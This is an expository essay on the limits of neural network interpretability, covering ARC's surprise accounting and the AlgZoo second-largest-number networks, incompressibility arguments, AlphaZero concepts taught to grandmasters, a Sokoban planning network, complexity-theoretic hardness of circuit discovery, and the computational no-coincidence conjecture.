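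**Surprise accounting** measures, in bits, how much of a network's success still looks like luck. Calling one coin toss correctly counts as one bit of surprise, and calling ten in a row counts as ten. An explanation adds surprise whenever it relies on a check that could have turned out differently, such as finding that a certain weight is positive. The total also includes any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy after the explanation. Training selects one set of weights from many, and this selection can be measured in bits too. The center considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the bits of selection from training.

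### Two neurons that find the second-largest number

The center's researchers spent most of their time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read one number at a time and carry their activations from each step to the next. The smallest has two neurons and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. After studying it, the researchers could write down weights for a version that never makes a mistake.

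In the hand-built version, the first neuron adds the new number and the second subtracts it. Each neuron also subtracts its own previous activation and adds the other's, and negative totals become zero. For the numbers 3 and 5, it works as follows:

1. The neurons start at zero and read 3. Their totals are 3 and −3, so their activations are 3 and 0.
2. They read 5. The first neuron's total is 5 − 3 + 0, or 2. The second's is −5 − 0 + 3, or −2. Their activations are 2 and 0.
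3. The score for the first position is the first activation minus the second, or 2. The score for the second position is the reverse, or −2.

The first position has the higher score, which is correct because 3 is the second-largest number. If the input is 5 and then 3, the final activations are 0 and 2, so the second position has the higher score. The first neuron always ends up holding the amount, if any, by which the second number exceeds the first, and the second neuron holds the amount, if any, by which the first exceeds the second.

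The trained version has ten weights that follow roughly the same pattern. Each combination of active and inactive neurons reduces the calculation to a simple formula that applies to some pairs of inputs. The researchers divided the possible pairs into six regions and examined the formula in each. In four regions the formula always picks the right position. In the other two it weights the two numbers equally to within about one part in 2,048, so it fails only when the numbers are very close. From this they deduced an error rate of about one in 13,000, which nearly matched the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs to estimate the rate as accurately.

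The surprise came to about 40 bits. Of these, 14 came from the signs of ten weights and the sizes of four. Which number counted for more in each of the first four regions added another 4 bits, and the near-equality in each of the other two added 11. The researchers thought training had plausibly done about 40 bits of selection, so they considered the network fully understood.

| Weights | Neurons | Length of list | Accuracy | Hand-built version | Fully understood? |
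|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | Almost 100% | 100% | Yes |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 neurons | No |

The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. Even for the 32-weight network, the researchers thought checking every region separately would be too crude to count as an explanation. They found approximate symmetries that let one calculation stand for several, and they roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

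### Inside the 432-weight network

Checking regions was hopeless for the largest of the three networks, so the researchers looked for neurons with recognisable jobs. Neurons 2 and 4 keep track of the largest number so far. Neuron 2 stores the previous maximum, and neuron 4 stores the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. With slightly idealised weights, the list 3, 1, 5, 2 gives:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum of the two |
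|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Neuron 7 holds the maximum minus the latest number. At the end of this list, that is 5 − 2 = 3. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the number before the latest one. Without the 5, the maximum is 3, so neuron 6 holds 3 − 2 = 1. The difference between the two neurons shows that the number left out was the largest, and neuron 6 now contains information about the second-largest. Neuron 1 leaves out the number one place earlier than neuron 6 does. With 22 neurons, the researchers built a network that leaves out each of the ten positions in turn and was right 99% of the time.

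The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it can't be an exact copy of that design. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and the researchers could not match them to neurons in the hand-built version. Their formulas for the five neurons are also approximate, with larger errors for more complex neurons. They had no adequate way to calculate the network's accuracy from what they knew, and called that calculation a formidable research challenge.

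One reader who took up the announcement's challenge found that four of the neurons, including one that the center had not described, closely followed a combination of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, in proportions that depended on how long ago the largest had appeared. Another reader, Keane, replaced all but the two largest numbers in each list with zeros, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. This suggests that the smaller numbers cause its mistakes by interfering with a method that otherwise works. Keane also found that the pattern of active and inactive neurons was fairly predictable after a large number arrived. Once that pattern is known, a simple formula describes the rest of the run. But the readers learned this by running the network, and a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce it from the weights.

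As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a full explanation of the 432-weight network, either by hand or with AI agents. This is only weak evidence that the network can't be fully explained, because few people may have tried for long. The center is still working on the general problem. *Returning to ARC*, a post by its returning executive director, describes finding mechanistic explanations as the center's main focus for the next six months.

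### Deduction on random networks

In May 2026 the center's researchers reported that deduction could be more efficient than sampling on much larger networks, provided the weights were random. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated a network's average output without running it on any inputs. To see why this is possible, suppose one neuron's total input follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the neuron turns negative totals into zero. A formula gives its average activation as 0.399, while an estimate from 1,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.018.

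In a full network, the activations of different neurons are correlated and no longer exactly follow a bell curve. Wu and colleagues calculated how each layer changed the averages, then the correlations, then more complicated departures from the bell curve. Across a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, this was more accurate than sampling for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. They also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their best method needs less computation than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof covers only certain kinds of neuron, not the kind used in the experiments.

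Networks with random weights have learned nothing, so they contain no learned algorithm to discover. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, which proves the simplest case and then shows how to get from each case to the next. The next step would be to update the estimate as training changes the weights. One idea in the post is to find a more structured kind of randomness that could have produced the trained weights. The researchers call handling trained networks essential, but they have not yet done it.

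The method also suits wide networks with few layers. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error depends on the ratio of layers to width, which is 4/256 in their main example. The 432-weight network has 16 neurons and repeats its calculation ten times. If each repetition counts as a layer, its ratio is 10/16, 40 times as high. The small network may therefore be harder for this method than a large one, even without considering the effects of its training.

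### Why the larger AlgZoo network remains unexplained

The 432-weight network counts as unexplained partly because the standard is strict. Nanda and colleagues confirmed their explanation of addition by altering their network and then running it, so their tests were not mechanistic estimates. By most researchers' standards, the 432-weight network is already partly understood. There are formulas for five of its neurons, and people have built a more accurate network on the same principle.

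The Alignment Research Center's standard also measures something other than human understanding. The center's *Competing with sampling* contrasts its goal of "full, algorithmic understanding" with the partial, human understanding that most interpretability research aims for. Wu and colleagues' method can track 32,896 variances and covariances for one layer of 256 neurons. It predicts the output well, but nobody could hold that many numbers in mind. An estimate can therefore pass the center's test without helping anyone understand the network. People can also understand a good deal about a network that fails the test.

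A looser standard would not remove the problem entirely, because most of the neurons still have no description. The difficulty may lie partly in the network itself. It gets about one list in 21 wrong, and a full explanation has to cover its mistakes as well as its successes. The adding network makes no mistakes, and mathematicians had worked out the theory of its task long before anyone trained it. Nobody has found comparable mathematics for a 16-neuron network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers. However, multiplication networks also looked irregular until Nguyen reordered the numbers, so the 11 unexplained neurons may look irregular only because nobody has the right concept.

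The hand-built network with 22 neurons could serve as a positive control. If researchers can't calculate its 99% accuracy from its weights with as little compute as sampling takes, knowing the mechanism is not enough to pass the test, and they need better ways to turn an explanation into an estimate. If they can do it for the hand-built network but not the trained one, the remaining difficulty is more likely to lie in how the trained network works.

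## Game-playing networks and the argument that no short description exists

The best-studied AlgZoo networks have at most 432 weights, few enough to print on a page. A network that recognises photographs or plays Go well has millions. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that nobody will ever explain such a network briefly, because its weights contain knowledge of the world, most of which is a long list.

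They use balloons as an example. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and a famous song is about red ones. None of these facts follows from the others, so a complete account of what someone knows about balloons has to include each one. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object. The training code can be short because the network learns this knowledge from training examples, but a faithful account of the trained network might be barely shorter than its weights.

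Some evidence supports this argument. Engineers can shrink a network by training a smaller one to imitate it, but by 2019 they could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers for networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The small networks were also no easier to understand than the large ones.

### From a thermostat to Go

A system is compressible if a much shorter description can do the same job. A thermostat is highly compressible, since two temperatures and a switch describe nearly everything it does. So is tic-tac-toe. It has 255,168 possible games, but Lillicrap and Kording give three rules that make a player unbeatable. Some trained networks are also highly compressible. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a small network whose whole method is given in the paper's title.

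Lillicrap and Kording use Go as a contrasting example. People have long tried to reduce the game to instructional books, largely without success. They think this is because the rules of good play are heavy-tailed, so the rules left out of any short list still matter a lot in total. Suppose the second most useful rule contributes half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The best ten rules then contribute 2.9 times as much as the first alone, but the next 990 add another 4.6 times as much. A short book would therefore miss most of the skill, even though no single missing rule would matter much.

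They also point to the huge number of possible Go games, but this is weaker evidence because a short rule can cover a huge number of games. In Nim, for example, players take counters from heaps, and one short rule gives the winning move however many counters there are.

A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and nobody could list their positions. Yet temperature and pressure are enough to predict how the air will behave when heated or squeezed. Many neuroscientists hope that brains have a similar description, at a level between single cells and behaviour, but Lillicrap and Kording doubt it. Averages work for a gas because its molecules are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past. Each brain cell, however, may be unique and may carry traces of events since the animal's birth. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a rough model of eye movements, for example, could be useful,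 but they think a compact model could not perform a task that depends on a complicated world.

### Whether the training code is enough

Lillicrap and Kording conclude that researchers should try to understand how a network learns, because this can be described briefly. A paper about a new network typically describes its architecture, the error that training reduces and the rule for changing the weights. Readers can adapt these to other problems, whereas the trained weights are useful only for the original task. Lillicrap and Kording recommend that neuroscientists likewise study how the brain learns instead of trying to describe how it works once it has learned.

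In their reply, *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, Ierusalem and Senin (2019) object that understanding a network's code is not the same as understanding the network. Programmers can say how a mistake in a program will affect the rest of it, but they often can't do this for a mistake in a network's architecture and have to try things until something works. Ierusalem and Senin also doubt that shortness is what makes code understandable. If a model had 1,000 weights and 10,000 lines of code, they argue, people would still understand the code better than the weights. AlgZoo supports this doubt, because its 432-weight network is very short and still mostly unexplained.

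They dislike the comparison with a gas for a different reason, which is that temperature and pressure cover so few of the facts about a gas that settling for similar measures of a network would be like giving up the study of networks. This seems too strict, because an engineer who wants to know whether a boiler will burst needs the pressure, not the position of each molecule.

The argument from incompressibility has another difficulty when a network learns by playing against itself, because such a network needs no photographs or other outside data. The training code, the rules of the game and the starting point of the random-number generator fit on a few pages and together determine the weights, so in a strict mathematical sense they are a complete description of the network. They would not help anyone explain a move, because the only way to get from them to the move is to repeat the training.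 People lack a description that is both short and quick to use. Lillicrap and Kording's claim about balloons does not settle whether one exists for Go or chess, where there are no outside facts to list.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess is a good place to look for such descriptions, because players have spent centuries naming its ideas. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game entirely by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

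Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations and evaluating the positions they lead to. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with others it had rejected, and looked for a direction along which the activations measured higher at each step of the preferred one. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they looked for a lower measurement instead. Many directions can meet these conditions, so they chose one that used as few activations as possible. They used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because the difference probably involved something learned late in training.

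Most of the directions were useless, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two stages. They first checked whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. They chose a version that picked the same move as the finished one in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. As a control, they also trained earlier versions on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these improved much less.

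The other stage checked for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each direction from patterns common in grandmasters' games, then from patterns common in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always did better, which removed another 27.1%. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both stages.

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, with no names or explanations, and tried to find the best continuation. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

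| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 with these results. The gain is therefore less certain, though probably still real.

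The cause of the gain is less clear. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a grandmaster might start looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. They could have tested it by giving other grandmasters random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they did with the artificial pupils. Without that control, the study is only moderate evidence that the players learned those specific concepts.

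In a puzzle illustrating one concept, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. In AlphaZero's line, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later. This is normally a bad trade, but here White stands better because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king. Without that advance, White would be losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept improved from zero out of four to two out of four.

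Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats for long-term aims, but admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles that illustrate it have in common. The grandmasters learned from examples, as a network does, so their success does not show that anyone could write the concept down. But the lesson can be short for someone who already knows a great deal of chess, since four solved puzzles per concept seem to have been enough.

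Another chess network gives some support to the pessimists. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain no concepts that people could learn, or they may contain unfamiliar ones that people could learn. Schut and colleagues found their teachable concepts in late layers of AlphaZero, so the lower scores don't rule out the second possibility.

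### A planner inside a Sokoban network

Identifying a few concepts in a network doesn't explain how it chooses its moves. Researchers have come closer to explaining this for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each is on a target. The player can't pull, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Planning Behavior in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso and Taufeeque, 2024) describes a network with 1.29 million weights that sometimes paces about before it acts, although training penalised every step. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) confirms an earlier team's finding that such a network solves more levels when it gets extra computation. Both results suggest planning, but the training code includes no planning procedure.

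Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues looked for the procedure in the weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). The network keeps 96 grids of activations, called channels, with one number for each square of the board. They inspected every channel and found that 59 stored parts of the plan. A high number in a "box right" channel, for example, means the network will push a box right when the box reaches that square.

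Suppose a box is four squares to the left of its target, with nothing in between. The "box right" channel becomes active at the box and on the square just before the target. Small sets of weights, called kernels, then spread each activation to the next square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two ends meet. Other kernels let the path turn a corner, but they are weaker, so paths tend to run straight. If a path runs into a wall, the wall produces negative numbers that spread back along the path and erase it, which lets a different path develop. When two paths require different pushes from the same square, the stronger activation suppresses the weaker.

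Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account in several ways:

- They erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier moves, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because 59 is more than 37, they also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, and the drop was 41.3%.
- They edited channels to make the network choose a different move. This worked 86.3% of the time for channels that track boxes and 53.2% for those that track the player. The player channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, which probably explains the lower figure.
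- They changed the negative numbers to positive ones where the network was about to abandon part of a path. In the channels that store distant plans, this kept the path alive 85.1% of the time. In those that store the next few moves, it did so only 48.9% of the time.
- They trained four more networks from different random weights and found the same kinds of channel and kernel.

They also used the account to fix a fault. The network had trained on 10 × 10 boards and failed on some much larger ones because activations faded along the path. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels up to 25 × 25, whereas it had failed on any above 15 × 15. Lazebnik had this kind of repair in mind, where a part looks intact but is out of adjustment. However, the results did not fully match the theory. Adjusting only the path channels' kernels worked less well than adjusting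 a broader set of weights, and a factor of 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop on a 40 × 40 board.

Another experiment supports Ierusalem and Senin's objection. The training code subtracts 0.1 points for each step, so someone who had read only the code would expect the network to choose short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues gave it a choice between routes of 13 and 7 squares, and started it with both plans two squares short of the target. It took the longer route. The network has no separate measure of length, and usually takes short routes only because plans for them reach the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues could not have learned this from the training code.

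The account is still incomplete. Twenty-one channels have no label, and nobody knows what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Moving the player by one square sometimes changes the network's plan for no apparent reason.

### Short accounts of parts of a network

Lillicrap and Kording could accept nearly all of these results. If good chess depends on thousands of rules, we would expect that a grandmaster could learn a few more, and AlphaZero as a whole could still have no short description. The Sokoban result is harder for them to accept, because it covers the main procedure of a network with more than a million weights. But Sokoban's rules take only a few sentences to state, and a network trained on photographs has to store far more information. The Sokoban network's unexplained choices could also be the first of many rare exceptions.

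Incompressibility therefore limits complete accounts much more than useful ones. Someone who wants to know where a box will go next can read a few channels. They would need a much longer account only to guarantee that the network will never do anything strange. Lillicrap and Kording's test is stricter than prediction, since it requires a description that a programmer could turn into a working player. Researchers could apply it to the Sokoban network by writing the network's procedure as an ordinary program and counting how often the program's moves match the network's.

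### Evidence that there is nothing to find

The failure to shrink ImageNet networks any further shows the limits of the methods of the time, but those networks may still have a middle-level description. A general proof that no such description exists is also out of reach. In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that, for any fixed set of axioms, there is a length beyond which nobody can use them to prove that a particular string of digits has no shorter description, even though most long strings have none.

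Researchers could still gather weaker evidence by writing descriptions of a network at many lengths, from ten rules to 100,000, and measuring how well each predicts the network's moves in new positions. If a middle-level description exists, accuracy should rise quickly up to some length and then level off. If accuracy kept rising slowly all the way to the full list of weights, for teams using very different concepts, the pessimists' case would be much stronger. The teams would also need a positive control, such as a network of similar size trained to follow a known procedure.

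Lillicrap and Kording's remarks about gases suggest a more direct test. Temperature is a good description of a gas because exchanging one molecule for another makes no difference. A middle-level description of a network also implies that some details don't matter, so researchers can scramble those details and check whether the network behaves the same way. The retrained Sokoban networks are a natural version of this experiment. They started from different random weights and had between 21 and 28 channels for boxes, but they developed similar kernels. If every attempt to ignore or rearrange details in a Go network damaged its play, however researchers grouped its parts, that would be a good reason to think it has no middle-level description.

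## Proofs that some questions about a network cannot be answered efficiently

Even if a network has a short description, finding that description could take too long. Computer scientists have proved that, if a famous conjecture is true, no method can quickly answer certain questions about every network. These proofs cover even methods that nobody has invented yet, but the questions are much narrower than "how does this network work?"

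### What a hardness proof shows

Suppose an investigator wants to find the smallest part of a 50-neuron network that can do the network's job alone. Each neuron is either in the part or out of it, so there are 2⁵⁰ possible parts, or about 1.1 quadrillion. A computer that tested a million a second would need about 36 years to test them all. With 60 neurons, it would need more than 36,000 years.

These numbers don't prove that the problem is hard, because there might be a shortcut. *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding* (Ramaswamy, 2019) gives the example of road maps. The number of routes between two places can grow exponentially with the size of the map, yet navigation software finds the shortest route without trying them all. A hardness proof has to show that no shortcut works in every case.

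Computer scientists call a method efficient if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. P is the class of problems that an efficient method can solve. NP is the class for which an efficient method can check a proposed solution. Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some solutions are easy to check but hard to find, though nobody has proved it. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence at 96%. Some problems in NP, called NP-complete, are so general that an efficient method for any one of them could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently.

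Researchers prove that a question about networks is hard by showing that a known hard problem can be rewritten as that question. For example, a town wants to build as few fire stations as possible while keeping every district within reach of one. This problem can be written as a network with one neuron for each possible site, which outputs 1, and one neuron for each district, which outputs 1 if the neuron for at least one site within reach does. The output neuron outputs 1 only if every district neuron does. The smallest part of this network that still outputs 1 contains the output neuron, all the district neurons and the fewest site neurons that cover the town. Anyone who could quickly find the smallest working part of any network could therefore quickly plan the fire stations of any town, which is possible only if P = NP.

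### Hard and easy questions about circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed many such questions for multilayer perceptrons, the plain layered networks that also form part of every transformer. They call a circuit sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when the other neurons are removed, and minimal if no smaller selection of its own neurons is sufficient. A minimal circuit need not be the smallest sufficient one in the network, just as a town may need all three of its fire stations even though two at other sites would have covered it.

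| Task | For one given input | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most a given size | Hard | Harder still |
| Find a minimal sufficient circuit of at most a given size | Hard | Hard |
| Find a minimal sufficient circuit of any size | Unknown | Unknown |
| Find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | Hard | Hard |
| Find a small set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit | Hard | Hard |
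| Count the sufficient circuits | Hard | Hard |
| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it can't lose | Fast | Unknown |

Even if a minimal circuit of any size will do, we can't always find one by removing neurons one at a time until every further removal does harm. Removing two neurons together can be harmless even when removing either one is not. In Fakhar and Hilgetag's Space Invaders network, cutting one loop froze the player, but cutting an input along with the loop did not.

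Requiring a circuit to work for every input makes the first task harder because solutions are no longer easy to check. An investigator can check a circuit on one input by running it and comparing its output with the network's, but checking it for every input requires showing that the two never disagree. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some published circuits matched a model on the test data but not elsewhere.

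Proofs also rule out efficient methods for several kinds of approximate answer. No efficient method can guarantee a sufficient circuit that is at most a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest, or get as close to the smallest as the user likes in exchange for more computing time. These results don't by themselves rule out an efficient method whose circuit is always at most, say, ten times the smallest size.

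Finding a small sufficient circuit remains hard even when the network is restricted to few layers, few inputs and outputs, and small weights. It also remains hard when the circuit is tiny, as researchers hope it will be. A network of a million neurons has about 8 × 10²⁷ possible sets of five neurons. If a related conjecture is true, no general method has a running time that grows with the size of the network at the same modest rate for circuits of every size.

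The task in the bottom row of the table is easy because the circuit may include superfluous neurons. Suppose a network has eight neurons, numbered 1 to 8. An investigator silences 1 to 4 and the behaviour persists, silences 1 to 6 and it disappears, then silences 1 to 5 and it persists. Neurons 6, 7 and 8 are therefore sufficient, and losing neuron 6 as well would break the behaviour, but neurons 7 and 8 may not be needed. Each test halves the range, so the number of tests grows very slowly with the size of the network. Ramaswamy, who defined this kind of circuit for brains, estimates that about 40 experiments would be enough for 100 billion neurons.

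A popular program from 2023 finds circuits by removing one component of a network at a time and leaving it out if the behaviour hardly changes. Because the program is efficient, it probably doesn't solve any of the hard problems. Adolfi and colleagues argue that it solves something like the easy problem, and that this is why its circuits can be informative but still contain surplus neurons or fail on new inputs.

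Another easy task is to find neurons that are strongly active for one set of inputs and not for another. A program only has to run the network and compare the activations with a threshold. The answer can still be misleading. Jonas and Kording asked nearly the same question about the 6502 and found transistors that seemed tuned to brightness.

### How many experiments a brain would need

Ramaswamy asked how many experiments it would take to understand how an animal's brain produces one behaviour, such as signalling that it has recognised a smell. The imaginary experimenter has the complete wiring diagram, records every neuron, and can stimulate or silence any group of them. Three of the paper's six questions concern groups of neurons that are enough for the behaviour, and three concern groups whose silencing always abolishes it. According to the paper, any general method for answering any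 one of the six would need exponentially many experiments, unless P = NP. The result would also hold for a perfect simulation of the brain. Strictly, the proof applies to the combined number of experiments and calculations needed to plan them, since an investigator with a perfect simulation and unlimited time for calculation might need few experiments.

The feasible number of experiments is small. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and an 80-year life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, so at one experiment a second, a lifetime would be too short to silence each neuron once.

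"Exponentially many" was too strong, because P ≠ NP excludes only running times that grow like a fixed power, and a running time can outgrow every fixed power without being exponential. Claims of exponential difficulty usually relied on a further conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to decide whether a logical formula can be satisfied grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI proved the hypothesis false in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports. This doesn't help investigators in practice, because the new algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. No computer could store a formula that large.

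### Rice's theorem and hidden programs

Rice's theorem, from 1953, is about properties of what a program computes, such as whether it ever prints the word "cat". It proves that no method can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This is because a program may run forever, and no general method can tell in advance whether it will. The theorem doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

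A network that classifies images always stops and has a finite number of possible inputs, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Someone could in principle test every input, but there are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels, so testing them all is impossible in practice. The theorem comes closer to applying to a language model that works in an endless loop and keeps unlimited notes.

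Under widely accepted assumptions, cryptographers can also rewrite a program so that it behaves as before but no efficient analysis can reveal how it works. A network could in principle be such a program, but this gives no reason to think ordinary training produces one.

### From hard questions to incomprehensible networks

A hardness proof shows that every method fails or takes too long on some networks, but those networks may be nothing like the ones people train. For example, a network that encodes the problem of where to place a town's fire stations is hard to analyse only if the problem is hard for that town, and for many real towns it is easy.

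Adolfi and colleagues defend studying the worst case by saying that researchers don't yet know what structure they can rely on in real networks. They accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the hard tasks easy, but say the evidence so far "speaks against this", because existing methods often disagree with each other and find circuits that don't work as expected. This is weak evidence of a computational limit, since poor methods can cause the same problems. Arora and colleagues made their circuits about 100 times smaller by measuring neurons in a different place, without having to solve an NP-complete problem.

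One of the proofs shows that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can find the smallest sufficient circuit in all but a small number of cases. This does not settle the question for ordinary networks, because the number of failures counts as small only if it grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, while the number of possible networks grows exponentially. The proof therefore does not rule out an efficient method that fails on one network in a hundred, which would still be very useful to researchers.

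Engineers routinely solve problems that are hard in the worst case. SAT solvers decide whether logical conditions can all be true, which is the original NP-complete problem, and often succeed with millions of variables. Subramanyan and colleagues used a prover to check whether some setting of a chip's inputs made a block of gates add correctly for every pair of numbers. Finding one circuit that works for every input has the same form and belongs to the same harder class. The prover succeeded on real chips, perhaps because their designers had kept the arithmetic in tidy blocks. Adolfi and colleagues suggest borrowing SAT solvers for the NP-complete tasks, but warn that people often overestimate how well such shortcuts can work.

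The tasks may also be a poor definition of understanding. Ramaswamy argues that an understanding is comprehensive only if it lets people answer the six questions quickly. By that standard, hardly anyone understands the 6502. An engineer can explain what each transistor does, but probably couldn't name the smallest set of transistors that would start Donkey Kong. Yet a machine that instantly named that set would have been little help to Jonas and Kording, who already had lists of transistors the game needed. Nanda and colleagues didn't need to find a network's smallest sufficient circuit to explain how it adds.

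Adolfi and colleagues write that their results "should not paralyze efforts to interpret neural network models". They recommend looking for easier questions whose answers are still useful, including questions that use concepts above the level of single neurons. Their definitions require a circuit to match the network's output exactly, and they suggest also studying the case where a near match is enough. That case is worth studying because most experimenters look for near matches.

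### A conjecture that surprising behaviour has a reason

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that when an outrageous coincidence seems to happen in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, we would expect someone to find out why. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, by Eric Neyman, turned this idea into a precise claim about circuits.

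The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. Inputs and outputs are strings of 3n binary digits. The supposed coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, 1,048,576 inputs end in ten zeros, and a random output has a one in 1,024 chance of ending the same way. About 1,024 of these inputs should therefore give outputs ending in ten zeros, and the chance that none does is about one in 10⁴⁴⁵.

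Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. If a circuit flips every digit, an input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones. According to the conjecture, every circuit with the property has a reason that can be written as a reasonably short "advice string", and there is an efficient program that checks the advice against the circuit. The program would accept at least one advice string for every circuit with the property, but none for 99% of random circuits.

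If the figure were 100%, the program would accept only proofs, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most experts reject. At 99%, the program can accept good evidence that falls short of proof. For example, if a circuit leaves the first third of its digits unchanged and scrambles the rest, only about one matching output is expected, so there is a 37% chance of none. Advice identifying the unchanged digits makes the property unsurprising, and the program should accept that advice even though the property may be false.

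A trained network is surprising in a similar way, because it does its task far better than a network with random weights. If the principle extends to networks, that success has a reason that a program could check. This would rule out a network working for no reason, but it is compatible with the hardness proofs, since a reason can be easy to check but hard to find. It also wouldn't guarantee that people could understand the network. The advice may be about as long as the circuit, so even a network with no short description could satisfy the conjecture.

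The center's first version of the conjecture concerned circuits that output 1 for every input. It failed because a checking program could try a few inputs without reading any advice. The current version might have a similar flaw. Neyman expects that, if it is true, nobody can prove it from the usual axioms of mathematics, because it seems impossible to rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. The center found that only some researchers shared the intuition behind the conjecture.

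As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) studies random neural networks instead of reversible circuits, which brings the conjecture closer to its intended subject. A post on the Alignment Forum, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, proves that a weak version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones under a further assumption. The center said in 2025 that a refutation might lead it to doubt that networks have explanations in its sense, and to change direction. Later that year it reorganised its work around the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling.

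## Whether intelligibility belongs to the system or to its investigators

A hardness proof applies to all investigators equally, but in the cases described so far, the investigators' training and ideas mattered a great deal. Engineers found adders in the same kind of chip that methods borrowed from neuroscience had failed to explain. A network that multiplies looked irregular until Nguyen put its numbers in a different order, which did not change the network itself. This suggests that whether a system is intelligible depends partly on who is studying it. Philosophers have argued about this question for decades, mostly with theories of nature in mind.

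### Theories that some scientists can use

In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), the philosopher Henk de Regt argues that to explain something, scientists must apply a theory to it, which takes skill as well as knowledge. He calls a theory intelligible if it has qualities that scientists value because they make it easier to use. Simplicity, mechanisms and mental pictures can all help, but different scientists benefit from different qualities. In a later abstract, *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values*, he says a theory is intelligible to scientists who are skilled enough to put it to good use.

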